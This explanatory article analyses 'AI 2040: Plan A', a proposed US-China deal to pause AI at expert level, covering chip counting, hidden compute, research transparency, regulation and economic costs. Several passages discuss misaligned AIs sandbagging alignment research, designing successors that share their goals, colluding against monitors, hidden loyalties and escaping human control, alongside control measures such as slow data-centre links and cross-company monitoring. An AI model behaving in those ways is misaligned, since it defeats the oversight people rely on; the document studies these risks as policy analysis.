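Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, found the point about scientists persuasive when a podcast host put it to him. According to a comment on the launch post, he said that regulation would have to do the "load-bearing" work of slowing algorithmic progress. So even if openness reduced investment in algorithms, Plan A would still need governments to identify dangerous ideas and stop companies from using them.

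Publishing everything also makes a major discovery more dangerous. If somebody found a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, almost anyone could use the published method, including people whose chips no inspector monitors. A reply defending the plan in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that such leaps have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without getting them to work, which suggests they are difficult to build. This is reasonable evidence of how hard the problem is for human researchers, but by the mid-2030s the scenario has huge numbers of expert-level AIs that could work on it if controls failed.

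### The case for restricting chips first

Forethought proposes the opposite approach, which is to ban building new data centers and chip factories at first and let AI improve slowly through software. Davidson's main concern is that Plan A builds up an enormous stock of computing power, which would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal collapsed.

He also argues that starting with software would keep more options open. If governments later decided they needed more chips, they could build them, although this would take time. If they built the chips first and then discovered that their safeguards didn't work, they would have to destroy valuable data centers and factories, which he expects people to be very reluctant to do.

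The drawback of Davidson's approach is that better software could leak to secret projects. He suggests tighter security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software designed for chips that secret projects don't have. He isn't sure whether his approach would be safer overall, and thinks the Plan A team isn't sure about its own either. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, supports a similar plan and guesses that heavily limiting the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

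According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, Larsen accepts that building data centers makes sense only if rapid scaling has large benefits, for instance because secret projects are a serious threat. Governments must also be able to verify what the data centers are doing and reliably destroy them if the deal fails.

Davidson's argument seems strong on the last condition. A government can reverse a chip buildup by destroying the chips, but it may not be willing to destroy a large part of its economy. The case for Plan A's approach is therefore stronger if the main danger is secret projects than if it is governments refusing to enforce the deal.

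### What the second pause is for

During the second pause, companies can keep running and selling expert-level AI, but they can't build anything smarter. On the scenario's default timeline, AI goes from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months. Plan A extends that to five years. Kokotajlo thinks researchers could probably solve alignment, but not in three months, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

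Researchers would spend much of that time using expert-level AIs to study alignment. But these AIs might themselves be misaligned, in which case they could deliberately do poor work or design a successor that shared their goals.

Plan A's first answer is AI control, which means precautions that should work even if the AIs try to evade them. Alexander describes data centers with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, and guards who search people for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries monitor each system and report anything suspicious to humans. Researchers also deliberately build misaligned AIs in very secure conditions to learn how dangerous such systems are and to test the defenses.

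With these protections in place, researchers would try to make expert-level AIs honest and cooperative by improving their training data, redesigning their training and examining what happens inside the models. They couldn't yet guarantee that the AIs would behave well in every situation. But if researchers trusted the AIs enough, they could run vast numbers of them to develop systems that people understand much better. Alexander hopes this might eventually lead to a more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove safe.

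Estimates of the work this involves range from a million researcher-years (Lifland) to tens of billions (Alexander). But the amount of labor may not be what limits progress, because people would still have to decide which results to trust. If the AIs doing the research are untrustworthy, a million researcher-years of their work could contain a great many mistakes that look correct.

People would also need to decide what they want the AIs to value. An AI could follow its government's orders, for example, or try to serve humanity as a whole. Alexander expects countries to make different choices, and the decision could take a long time even if the technical research went well.

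### When would the second pause end?

The second pause in the story lasts five years, but the plan allows it to continue indefinitely if researchers don't solve alignment. The AI Futures Project adds that if people can't control expert-level AI, the pause should begin at a lower capability level, where their controls still work.

The rules allow an indefinite extension, but it would become riskier over time for the same reasons AI 2040: Plan A gives for avoiding a long freeze. The deal could still fall apart, and better hardware would make it harder to police.

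The pause ends with a handover to AIs, once people are very confident that those AIs are aligned. Alexander says AIs would get the final say over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, such as control of nuclear weapons, while humans would still run the policy layer. An American president would still make day-to-day decisions, but if the president ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, an AI could refuse.

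Superintelligence doesn't have to follow the handover immediately. Making a superintelligence safe is harder than making an expert-level AI safe, so the AIs might need more time. In the scenario, they start an intelligence explosion soon after the 2040 handover, but Alexander says this is just for the sake of the story. He thinks people should let the AIs wait until 2100 if they want to. Delay would be much less dangerous once aligned AIs could stop people from breaking the deal or starting a nuclear war.

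### Could the world really stop at expert-level AI?

Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter, doesn't believe the second pause could work. He argues that many years of rapid progress, ending with millions of AIs as capable as top human experts, would produce superintelligence long before 2040. He would expect superintelligence within only a few years if something like Plan A began.

In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan asked who would build AI better than top experts. The defender argued that companies using legal chips would have to do their research openly and under strict rules. A secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the legal expert-level AIs for its research, because inspectors would monitor requests to those AIs. The defender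 said the team's current best estimate was a 10 percent chance that a secret project would reach AI better than top experts, undetected, before 2040.

Porter replied that he was worried about the AIs themselves. He compared them to a million digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann and said no amount of regulation would keep them within humanity's political order. On this view, asking which company or government would break the rules misses the danger.

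His objection is serious, because the pause limits how capable each AI is but not how many copies can run. Computing power keeps growing, so the number of copies can grow too. A large group of experts can do things no single expert can, and the AIs could work much faster than humans.

The plan's answer depends on control. The AI Futures Project told one skeptic that slowing down and requiring companies to prove their systems are safe should make control strong enough for AI at about the level of top experts. This might be true, especially if AIs from many companies monitor one another. But nobody has tested such controls on millions of expert-level AIs, and more monitors might not help if the AIs learned to cooperate against them.

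The same defender gave a much higher probability, about 50 percent, that the deal itself would dissolve or become significantly weaker before 2040. So even if expert-level AI is controllable, the world might not complete the five-year pause.

### What would a pause cost?

Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), published before Plan A, predicts that interest rates in 2029 would be about 7 percent with a pause and 11 percent without any AI regulation. The author says the analysis reflects what markets would expect in 2028, rather than a real estimate of what would happen without regulation.

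Interest rates tend to rise when people expect fast growth, because companies want to borrow more and people have less reason to save. The gap of four percentage points therefore suggests that investors would expect a pause to delay a lot of growth. But lower interest rates also make future profits more valuable today. At 11 percent, $100 in ten years is worth about $35 now, and at 7 percent about $51. A pause could hurt AI companies while raising the value of businesses that don't depend on rapid AI progress.

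According to the analysis, robotics would probably slow down only a little. Its author thinks AI is already almost intelligent enough for robots to transform the economy, and that most of the remaining work is ordinary engineering. With less AI training, robotics companies would also face less competition for resources.

A reader of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* objected that it seemed to confuse financial markets with the economy. If investors take their money out of AI, they will put it into something else. The lasting cost would come from delayed productivity gains, which share prices may not measure well.

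In *AI 2040: Plan A*, US output growth reaches slightly more than 80 percent a year in 2033 despite the restrictions, and stays at about that rate through 2039. Semafor makes the more modest claim that today's AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped now. If either is right, a pause would leave people much richer than they are today, though they would still give up whatever faster AI progress might have brought them sooner.

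The immediate shock could be a bigger political problem. One commenter on the launch post, who would rather dismantle the chip industry, guesses that Plan A would cause an initial stock market crash 30 to 50 percent as large as dismantling the industry would. Investors would see all training stop, and wouldn't know when it would resume or how much progress governments would allow. Another commenter replied that investors should also see a good chance of the pause ending soon and progress continuing as before.

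Neither of them estimated how far share prices would fall. But the crash would come at the start, years before most people benefited from expert-level AI, and a president would need to maintain the deal through it.

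## Who decides what may be trained once the first pause ends?

Under Plan A, governments decide what may be trained through the Consortium, which works as a standing negotiation among them rather than a single deciding body. Each government regulates its own companies. Total research transparency, which *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls the plan's "linchpin", lets every government see what companies in other countries are doing. A government that objects to a method then tries to get it banned for everyone.

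### What companies would have to publish

The rule covers the work of making a model, which Kokotajlo lists in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* as architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Companies would also publish the activity logs of their training data centers so that outsiders could follow every step. Customers would use finished models in separate data centers, and their conversations would stay largely private.

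*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, works out how this could operate. Companies would still own the research data centers, but several companies would share each campus. American and Chinese auditors would check that every company recorded what it did. The records would go into three databases:

- A closed database would hold model weights, some training data and some training settings. Nobody could look at these directly, including the company's own researchers.
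- An internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. People working on the campus could read it.
- A public database would log everything that entered or left the campus.

Anyone could request material from the internal database, or ask an AI to search it and write a report, and the results would become public. Outsiders could also buy computing time on the campus and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers. A university group could use this access to test a company's safety claims.

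To keep model weights from leaking out along with the answers, each campus could send out only about one megabyte per second, or 86 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for code and papers. But the limit protects very large models better than smaller ones. At that rate, copying out one terabyte of weights, about the size of some large open models, would take only 12 days, while 300 terabytes would take nearly ten years. Alexander says copying a model would take decades, so he must be assuming enormous models or a slower connection. For smaller models, security would depend more on someone noticing disguised weights in the outgoing data.

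### Why the weights would stay secret

Publishing a model's weights gives other people the model itself, while publishing the method for building it still leaves them needing the chips to train it. The AI Futures Project opposes releasing frontier weights because it would greatly speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. The supplement says that neither effect is necessarily fatal, but that keeping weights secure will probably be essential once AI matches top human experts.

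The plan therefore bans new advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such models are popular. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old.

The ban conflicts somewhat with Plan A's aim of spreading power. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, argues that open-weight models help prevent concentration of power, though they require strong defenses against misuse. Under Plan A, most people could use frontier AI only through a company, which could refuse their requests or come under pressure from its government. Plan A proposes to address this by having many competing companies in many countries.

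Kokotajlo has since said, in a reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban. That may be true in the early years, but it is hard to reconcile with the supplement's warning about expert-level models.

The ban also wouldn't let governments recall weights that people have already downloaded. In a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader worries that newly published techniques could make existing open models dangerously capable. Total research transparency would keep supplying such techniques. Governments' best remaining defense would be to control chips, since major retraining needs a lot of them.

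### From a published method to a ban

When a company finds a better way to train AI, rival companies, academics and nonprofits see the work in the public records and publish their own assessments. Regulators in each country read these and decide whether to object. If the regulators disagree, their governments bargain. In the scenario, countries end up banning worldwide whatever "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe.

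Governments would also have to agree on how fast the capability ceiling should rise and which safety research is worth doing despite making AI more capable. Some of these choices would be hard even for well-informed people. A new architecture, for example, might be easier for humans to understand but need less training data, which would help a secret project.

In an example the scenario sets in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Continual learning could be enormously valuable, but it would also undermine safety cases, the structured arguments companies make that their systems are safe. Those arguments rely on studying a model before its release, and a model that keeps learning could pick up new abilities afterward.

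Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice the result and argue about it. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and regulators work out the details.

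Transparency helps here because the Americans learn about the research while it is still preliminary. In a secret race, they might not hear of it until the company released a product. But the ban comes after publication, so anyone running a secret project already knows that the approach is promising. Governments can still stop companies from using the approach in licensed data centers.

It would be a harder test if an American company had made the discovery and Chinese regulators wanted the ban. The President would then have to overrule American regulators and a powerful industry because Beijing was worried.

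### The case for letting everyone look

Today, a regulator who wants to know whether a new method is dangerous mostly has to ask the company that invented it. The company's staff have the latest information but also a large conflict of interest. Rival companies would be more willing to point out the dangers, although all the companies might oppose rules that affected the whole industry. Publishing the research would let regulators hear from people who don't work for any AI company.

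Ajeya Cotra of METR saw how difficult the current system is when she ran a months-long assessment of the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the material. When more people saw it, they raised many points that the group hadn't considered.

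Her experience is good evidence that outsiders learn more when they can look for themselves, but weaker evidence for publishing everything, because giving more experts confidential access would have solved many of the same problems. Cotra favors total research transparency but expects the world to end up with a more limited system based on outside auditors. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with that as a fallback, but he worries that companies or governments could corrupt the auditors, and that auditors do worse work when they can't discuss what they see with outsiders.

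The supplement compares total research transparency with three alternatives:

| Option | Who sees new research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks (rough guess) | How well informed the public debate on safety is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67 percent | Very |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, with edited reports for the public | 47 percent | Depends on the editing |
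| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave or send information out | 14 percent | Not informed |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Filtered transparency wouldn't keep many more secrets than full publication, because researchers would remember algorithms when they went home. Stopping most leaks would mean keeping the researchers on the campus and cutting them off from the outside world. If these guesses are roughly right, partial secrecy would exclude most scientists for a fairly small gain in security. But the authors say they aren't security experts and would like experts to make their own estimates.

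The AI Futures Project chooses openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Public records would also make cheating harder, since a company couldn't predict what thousands of outsiders would look for.

Making all research public would also let companies see whether their rivals were working on something dangerous. For example, many researchers want AI to keep reasoning in readable language, but each company has a reason to explore unreadable "neuralese" in case a competitor develops it first. With public research, a company could see that nobody was making a serious attempt. With private audits, a company that had invested in neuralese might try to persuade its government that the technique was safe.

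Openness would also weaken the power of individual companies, since anyone who trained a hidden loyalty into a model would leave evidence. Kokotajlo gives the example of researchers finding that Claude is biased toward Anthropic. People could examine how Anthropic trained it and judge whether the bias was deliberate. If a company said regulators were punishing it for political reasons, the public and the courts could also check whether the evidence justified the decision.

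According to the supplement, one risk of openness is that it could encourage "safety theater". A company that must publish every result might avoid tests that could make its models look bad, and those are often the tests regulators most need. Outsiders could run many of these tests instead if they could afford the computing time.

### Can regulators recognize a dangerous method?

Even regulators with access to all the evidence would have to interpret it, often while companies and foreign governments pressed them for a particular answer. A worrying test result could be a real warning or a statistical fluke, and a convincing safety case could contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. More evidence would help, but it wouldn't remove the need for judgment. The plan's own account of how it could fail includes regulators who defer too much to companies and leaders who underestimate risks because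 they want their projects to succeed.

The commenter who imagined the subtly smarter Indian model describes how a regulator could struggle. In this scenario, the American agency has only 200 employees, who are trying to understand what the Indian company did while also handling complaints about biased European AI, persuasive Brazilian AI and an ocean data center that harms fish. A month later, a study suggests that the new technique might make models more inclined to scheme. The agency takes another month to bring this to the President, who is busy with a war in the Middle East and other matters.

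The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. A twofold slowdown would be far too little on its own if AI sped up software research 25-fold or more, as it does in the scenario's racing branch. That would be a serious problem for Plan A, which relies mainly on regulation to slow algorithmic progress.

The staffing problem looks fixable. Governments that considered AI a threat to human survival could hire many more people, and AI assistants could help sort through the complaints. Ambiguous evidence is harder to deal with. Regulators can explain exactly why the method in the continual-learning example is dangerous, but they have no such reason to object to a slightly better training dataset, even though many small improvements could together push AI past the agreed ceiling.

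### Publishing can't be undone

One reader of the launch post prefers policies that are easier to change later than total research transparency, because ending transparency wouldn't take back what companies had already published. The AI Futures Project's main safeguard is to prevent dangerous algorithms from being developed, which requires regulators to recognize a dangerous line of research before it succeeds.

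Computer security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. According to *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), they developed norms for balancing openness against its possible harms. For example, researchers often report a software flaw privately and give the manufacturer time to fix it before publishing it. But there may be no fix for an algorithm that lets people build dangerous AI with far fewer chips. Delaying its publication would help only if governments used the time to strengthen other controls.

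One critic of the launch post wants to punish people for spreading advanced AI knowledge, and points out that the United States has restricted military radar research since the Second World War. Under this proposal, researchers would need security clearances, and Chinese and American officials would always be present in each other's AI laboratories. Kokotajlo replied that the proposal would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases, but he was open to it if there was enough political will and a way to reduce the harms.

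Another commenter noted that both governments would still know about any discovery. If a discovery made superintelligence possible with few chips, each government could use it without the other finding out. Secrecy might keep the method from universities and terrorists, but the two governments would be best able to break the deal secretly.

### Bargaining without a rulebook

Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor each other's chips, but gives little detail on how they would agree on what those chips may be used for. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this leaves out half of the deal. International agreements usually limit what countries can bargain over and how. The post gives the example of the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are supposed to allow outcomes that differ from what the more powerful country could impose. Even without an agreement, Xi and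 the President could have argued about continual learning, as long as they both knew about it.

The post's author also sees little reason to expect wise decisions from countries that bargain according to their power. In the scenario, the Consortium makes several good choices, such as requiring publicly released AIs to be bad at AI research. The author can't tell whether these choices are a forecast or a hope.

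A commenter on the launch post thinks the scenario overstates the role of personal diplomacy, because countries normally cooperate through set procedures. Kokotajlo's comparison with the wartime alliance, which Rodriguez and Cox reported, partly answers this. Hundreds of officials in constant contact could settle many disputes before their leaders got involved. But they would still need to know what would happen if they couldn't agree.

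Replying to the LessWrong post, Kokotajlo said his team had debated how much structure to include and thought it was right to leave countries to "muddle through" case by case. He invited the critic to propose a better international structure and said the team might put more effort into designing one itself.

Even a loose deal would probably improve on the present, when each government can easily miss dangerous research in the other country. Formal procedures also have limits. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A court for AI disputes could fail in the same way if a powerful country disliked its rulings.

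But the deal could set some rules without creating a court, such as what happens while the two countries disagree. If either one objected to a method, companies might have to stop using it until both governments approved. In the 2031 example, Xi would then know before the call that the Chinese company couldn't go ahead without American consent. Either country could abuse this rule to block its rival's best ideas. The deal could instead allow a method until both countries agreed to ban it, but then a government could drag out the talks while its own companies kept using it.

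## How would hidden chips be found, and how far could a secret project get?

The Consortium can control training only on chips whose location its members know. If a government hid enough chips, it could keep training in secret while its rival obeyed the ceiling. Plan A therefore starts with a count of the world's AI chips, and it also models how far a secret project could get with any that inspectors miss.

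### Counting the chips

In the plan Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and then move the new and existing chips into whitesites, where each side can audit the other.

He considers new chips easy to control. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, including those of TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC. The two governments would tell these companies to ship only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check that they did.

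Existing chips take more work to account for because they are already spread around the world. Hamamoto reports that the scenario's declarations start with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their suppliers, including the chip factories, also declare their large sales. Within a year, governments have accounted for the chips of every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI compute. That threshold is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, or roughly $18 million worth at the scenario's prices.

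Buyers and sellers both declare their chip sales, so each sale is recorded twice, as in double-entry bookkeeping. If Nvidia reports selling 50,000 chips to a cloud company that reports buying 40,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 10,000. Analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's data centers. By the end of the first year, each government is confident that the other isn't hiding more than about 1 percent of AI compute.

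In the scenario, about 1 percent of compute sales can't be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had taken the chips out of service. Satellite images later reveal data centers containing half of this missing compute. For the remaining 0.5 percent, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. The offer might well persuade a company that bought smuggled chips for profit, but it would do little to persuade a government agency that was hiding chips.

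The chips then go to a limited number of licensed sites, called whitesites, where monitoring equipment can check how they are being used. A count alone would go out of date, because a chip that an inspector sees in March could be somewhere else by April. Guarding these sites is also easier than repeatedly searching whole countries.

### Where the records could fail

Other researchers also favor tracking chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by advisers to the UN, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers do. The two approaches it describes are controlling the movement of chips and modifying their design. Plan A's initial count has to rely on the first, since nobody can redesign the millions of chips already in use.

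Comparing the records of buyers and sellers works best when they answer to different governments. Beijing can't easily make Nvidia falsify its sales records. But if SMIC made chips for Huawei and Huawei sold them to a Chinese state project, the Chinese government could pressure all of them to leave the sale out of their records. Inspectors would then have to estimate how many chips SMIC had made from other evidence, such as its machines, materials purchases and electricity use. Friedman objects that the plan isn't really "trustless", partly because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations.

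Chips have also gotten past existing controls. *The H20 Problem*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes the production of cutting-edge chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) directly for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules. These leaks happened at the factories, where Alexander expects control to be easiest. Auditors from a rival government would probably catch more of them than export enforcement has, but the auditors would arrive after years of production.

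Legal purchases are easier to trace. The same report notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained state-of-the-art models on American chips that were sold legally because the restrictions came late. High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies). An A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, so this stock comes to a little over 3,000 H100-equivalents, which would be just enough to fall under the second round of declarations.

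A government could try to stay below that threshold by spreading purchases among front companies. To collect 500,000 H100-equivalents, it would need about 180 companies, each holding slightly fewer than 2,800. The hardware would cost around $3 billion at the scenario's prices, which a large country could easily afford. But suppliers' records would show the sales, and dozens of unknown companies buying almost the same number of chips would look suspicious.

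Some chips might be off limits to inspectors. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Neither military would want its rival to examine the computers in its drones and warships, and neither could move those computers to a whitesite. A government could exaggerate how many chips its weapons needed and send the surplus to a secret project. The chips in a weapon may be poorly suited to training large models, but inspectors would have trouble confirming where each chip had gone.

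A secret factory would be a bigger problem, because it could keep supplying new chips after the count. To make the most advanced chips, it would need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells. But a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed by OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes the Economist as saying that Reuters reported this in December, that the prototype had not yet made working chips, and that the Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028.

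This case gives some support to both sides. China kept the machine out of the news for most of a year, even though it fills almost an entire factory floor. But journalists found out about it, and a working chip factory would be much larger and need far more people.

### How much would stay hidden?

The figures quoted for uncounted compute measure different things. Alexander says the authors expect to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent unaccounted for. Hamamoto's figure of about 1 percent comes from the main scenario, and he recommends citing the two separately.

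The scenario's supplement on covert projects gives the most precise estimate of how much compute China could acquire covertly. It considers a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the deal, and assumes that the United States also carries out its side competently. The supplement's 80 percent confidence interval is that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reader quotes the supplement in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the team's list of open questions.

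| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.5 percent (*Introducing Plan A*) | Existing chips that the two governments fail to locate |
| About 1 percent (Hamamoto) | The most that each government thinks the other could be hiding after the first year |
| 0.5 percent (Hamamoto) | Compute sales that remain untraced after the satellite search |
| 0.1 to 1.4 percent (*Additional research for Plan A*) | World compute that a well-run Chinese effort could divert without clear evidence reaching the United States |
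| About 99 percent (Friedman) | World compute that declarations and monitoring equipment would need to cover |

These figures are roughly compatible. Alexander's 1.5 percent is close to the pessimistic end of the supplement's range, while 0.1 percent is the optimistic end, not the expected result. Friedman's 99 percent is a target for the whole system, and reaching it would require finding the chips and installing monitoring equipment.

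The percentage also depends on whose chips are counted. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 1.5 million is about 0.75 percent of the total. If China owned a tenth of those, 1.5 million would be 7.5 percent of China's chips. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of *China's* chips were in whitesites, which is a much stronger claim than the supplement's estimate about world compute.

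The hidden share of world compute would shrink quickly if governments really controlled new production. According to Hamamoto, world compute in the scenario reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, so a hidden stock of 1.5 million would be 0.0025 percent of it. The secret project would then be much weaker relative to the legal AI industry, but it would still have as many chips as before.

*Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that they remain quite uncertain. The estimate depends on how well future officials do their jobs and how many chips have already gone missing, and no one can measure either today.

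### Could a government hide half a million chips?

In one branch of the scenario, China runs a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. This is small compared with the industry in 2029 but very large by earlier standards. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a cluster of about 100,000 chips that xAI built in Memphis as matching the scale of leading US training runs. The secret project would have roughly five times as much computing power.

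A secret project would also need a lot of electricity. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 500,000 of them would draw around 700 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Chips that were four times as efficient would need about 175 megawatts, still enough for a small city. Power lines and utility records could reveal a site that size if it used the public grid. A site with its own supply, such as a hydroelectric dam, would be harder to spot. The river could also carry away some of the heat that satellites might otherwise detect.

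The government could instead divide the chips among 50 ordinary-looking buildings. Each would hold 10,000 chips and, with the more efficient hardware, draw 3.5 megawatts. But CSIS argues that a country's position in the AI race depends on how much compute it can concentrate in one laboratory, not on its national total. Splitting up the chips slows a large training run because machines in different buildings constantly have to exchange results. Researchers have trained models across distant sites with much less communication, but so far only well below frontier scale.

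This might be less of an obstacle for a project trying to automate AI research. It would use many of its chips to run AI researchers and small experiments, which are easier to split between buildings than a single huge training run. Scattering the chips would slow the project down but might not make it useless.

Staff could reveal the project even if satellites didn't detect it. A reader of the launch post estimated that spies would be more than 70 percent likely to uncover a secret project with around 100,000 chips, although he assumed the world had also dismantled its chip factories. Chip engineers, construction workers and electricians would all have to keep quiet, and some of them could defect or report the project for a reward.

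One author said that by 2040 in the scenario, reliable lie detectors and ways of monitoring AI that preserve privacy have made the two governments very confident that no secret project exists. He thinks inspectors would very likely have found a project of this size even without these inventions, but he is less sure. In the same discussion, an author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world that pauses at expert-level AI, and says the case for Plan A doesn't particularly depend on them. That seems right for the plan as a whole, but confidence that nobody is cheating partly depends on them. Lie detectors would also help only if governments let foreign inspectors question the officials who would know about a secret project.

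### Why would a year of work take more than ten?

One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post asked why China's secret project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when companies were publishing all their algorithms. The pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. But in the branch about the secret project, it seemed to the reader that AI surpasses top human experts around 2043 and reaches superintelligence around 2044.

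An author replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and that the secret project has very little of it. The project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 100 million used for AI research and development worldwide at the start of 2029.

If research speeds up fairly smoothly between the milestones of the racing timeline, the missing year would have contained roughly a thousand years of research at today's pace. Companies would reach that speed by running enormous numbers of AI researchers and experiments on their chips, which a secret project couldn't do with a small fraction of those chips.

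Two of the team's other estimates show roughly how the delay could reach ten years or more. A secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the leading laboratories' former compute, and Larsen expects a tenfold cut in research compute to slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold. If each further tenfold cut has the same effect, then a project with *k* times less compute is slower by a factor of

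6^(log₁₀ *k*).

For *k* = 30, this comes to about 14. A year of work would take 14 years, so a project that started in 2030 would finish in 2044, the same date as in the scenario. Such a simple calculation can't be expected to match so closely, but it shows that the date isn't arbitrary.

The result also depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. If 500,000 H100-equivalents are one-thirtieth of a leading laboratory's compute, the laboratory has 15 million. The table applies the same formula to other numbers of hidden chips. Its last column uses 3.5 and 8, the ends of Larsen's range for each tenfold cut in compute.

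| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Years needed, best guess | Years needed, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Optimistic end of the authors' range | 29 | 11 to 49 |
| 500,000 | The scenario's secret project | 14 | 6 to 22 |
| 1.5 million | The authors' median for diverted compute | 6 | 3.5 to 8 |
| 2.8 million | Pessimistic end of the authors' range | 4 | 2.5 to 4.5 |

The project finishes after the planned handover in 2040 if it has 500,000 chips, but in about 2036 if it has 1.5 million, the authors' median estimate. This comparison isn't entirely fair to Plan A because, as one author pointed out, the median doesn't yet account for detection, and a project with three times as many chips would be easier to find. But if inspectors didn't find it, the plan would have much less time than the scenario suggests.

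Alexander writes that a country that hid 1.5 percent of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. On these numbers, that could be true of 1.5 percent of China's chips, but it is hard to see how it could be true of 1.5 percent of the world's. That would be 3 million H100-equivalents, which would cut the time to between three and four years.

This formula leaves out parts of the full model, some of which would slow the project down. One reader believed that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of heavy use and hadn't seen the supplement address this. If he is right, a 14-year project would have to replace nearly all its chips at least twice while auditors watched every known factory. The formula also covers only the last year before superintelligence. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the scenario's deal begins a year before AI automates coding,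 so a secret project that stopped advancing then would have closer to two years of work left.

The same discussion describes secret projects as much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has automated coding. A project that already had such a system could immediately run it on the hidden chips, and it would have less research left to do. Reaching the deal even a year later could therefore undo much of the benefit of careful chip accounting.

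Public research would speed up the secret project, since most algorithmic progress would reach it. Nothing would stop the project from trying to rediscover the algorithms that everybody else had banned, so the plan depends on the project having too few chips to test many ideas.

The team estimates a 10 percent chance that a secret project succeeds undetected before 2040, taking such factors into account. The simple calculation suggests that most of the protection comes from either keeping the hidden stock of chips well below the median or finding the project early.

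### What if training becomes much cheaper?

All these estimates assume that powerful AI will continue to need many chips. The UN's advisers expect reliance on computing power to grow as AI becomes more capable. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom a critic quotes under the launch post, thinks it could fall. In his view, the main thing still needed for human-level AI is research by people who experiment with small models and publish what they learn. Once they find the right approach, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

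If Byrnes is right, finding 99 percent of the world's AI chips would still leave more than enough for a dangerous project. Computers that nobody thought to count might also be enough. Plan A would still slow down the companies that rely on huge data centers, but someone else could build dangerous AI first.

The human brain is a reason to take this possibility seriously. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of a million billion calculations per second. An H100 can do at least that many. If somebody discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain, a secret project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run the equivalent of more than a million people. The commenter also imagines a simulated brain running 100 times faster than a human one, which would gain 25 years of experience in three months.

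The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and people can know that such an algorithm is possible without knowing how to write it. An author replied that the commenter's point favored Plan A, which deliberately relies more on larger data centers than on better algorithms. But this approach doesn't help if an independent researcher, or the secret project itself, discovers such an algorithm.

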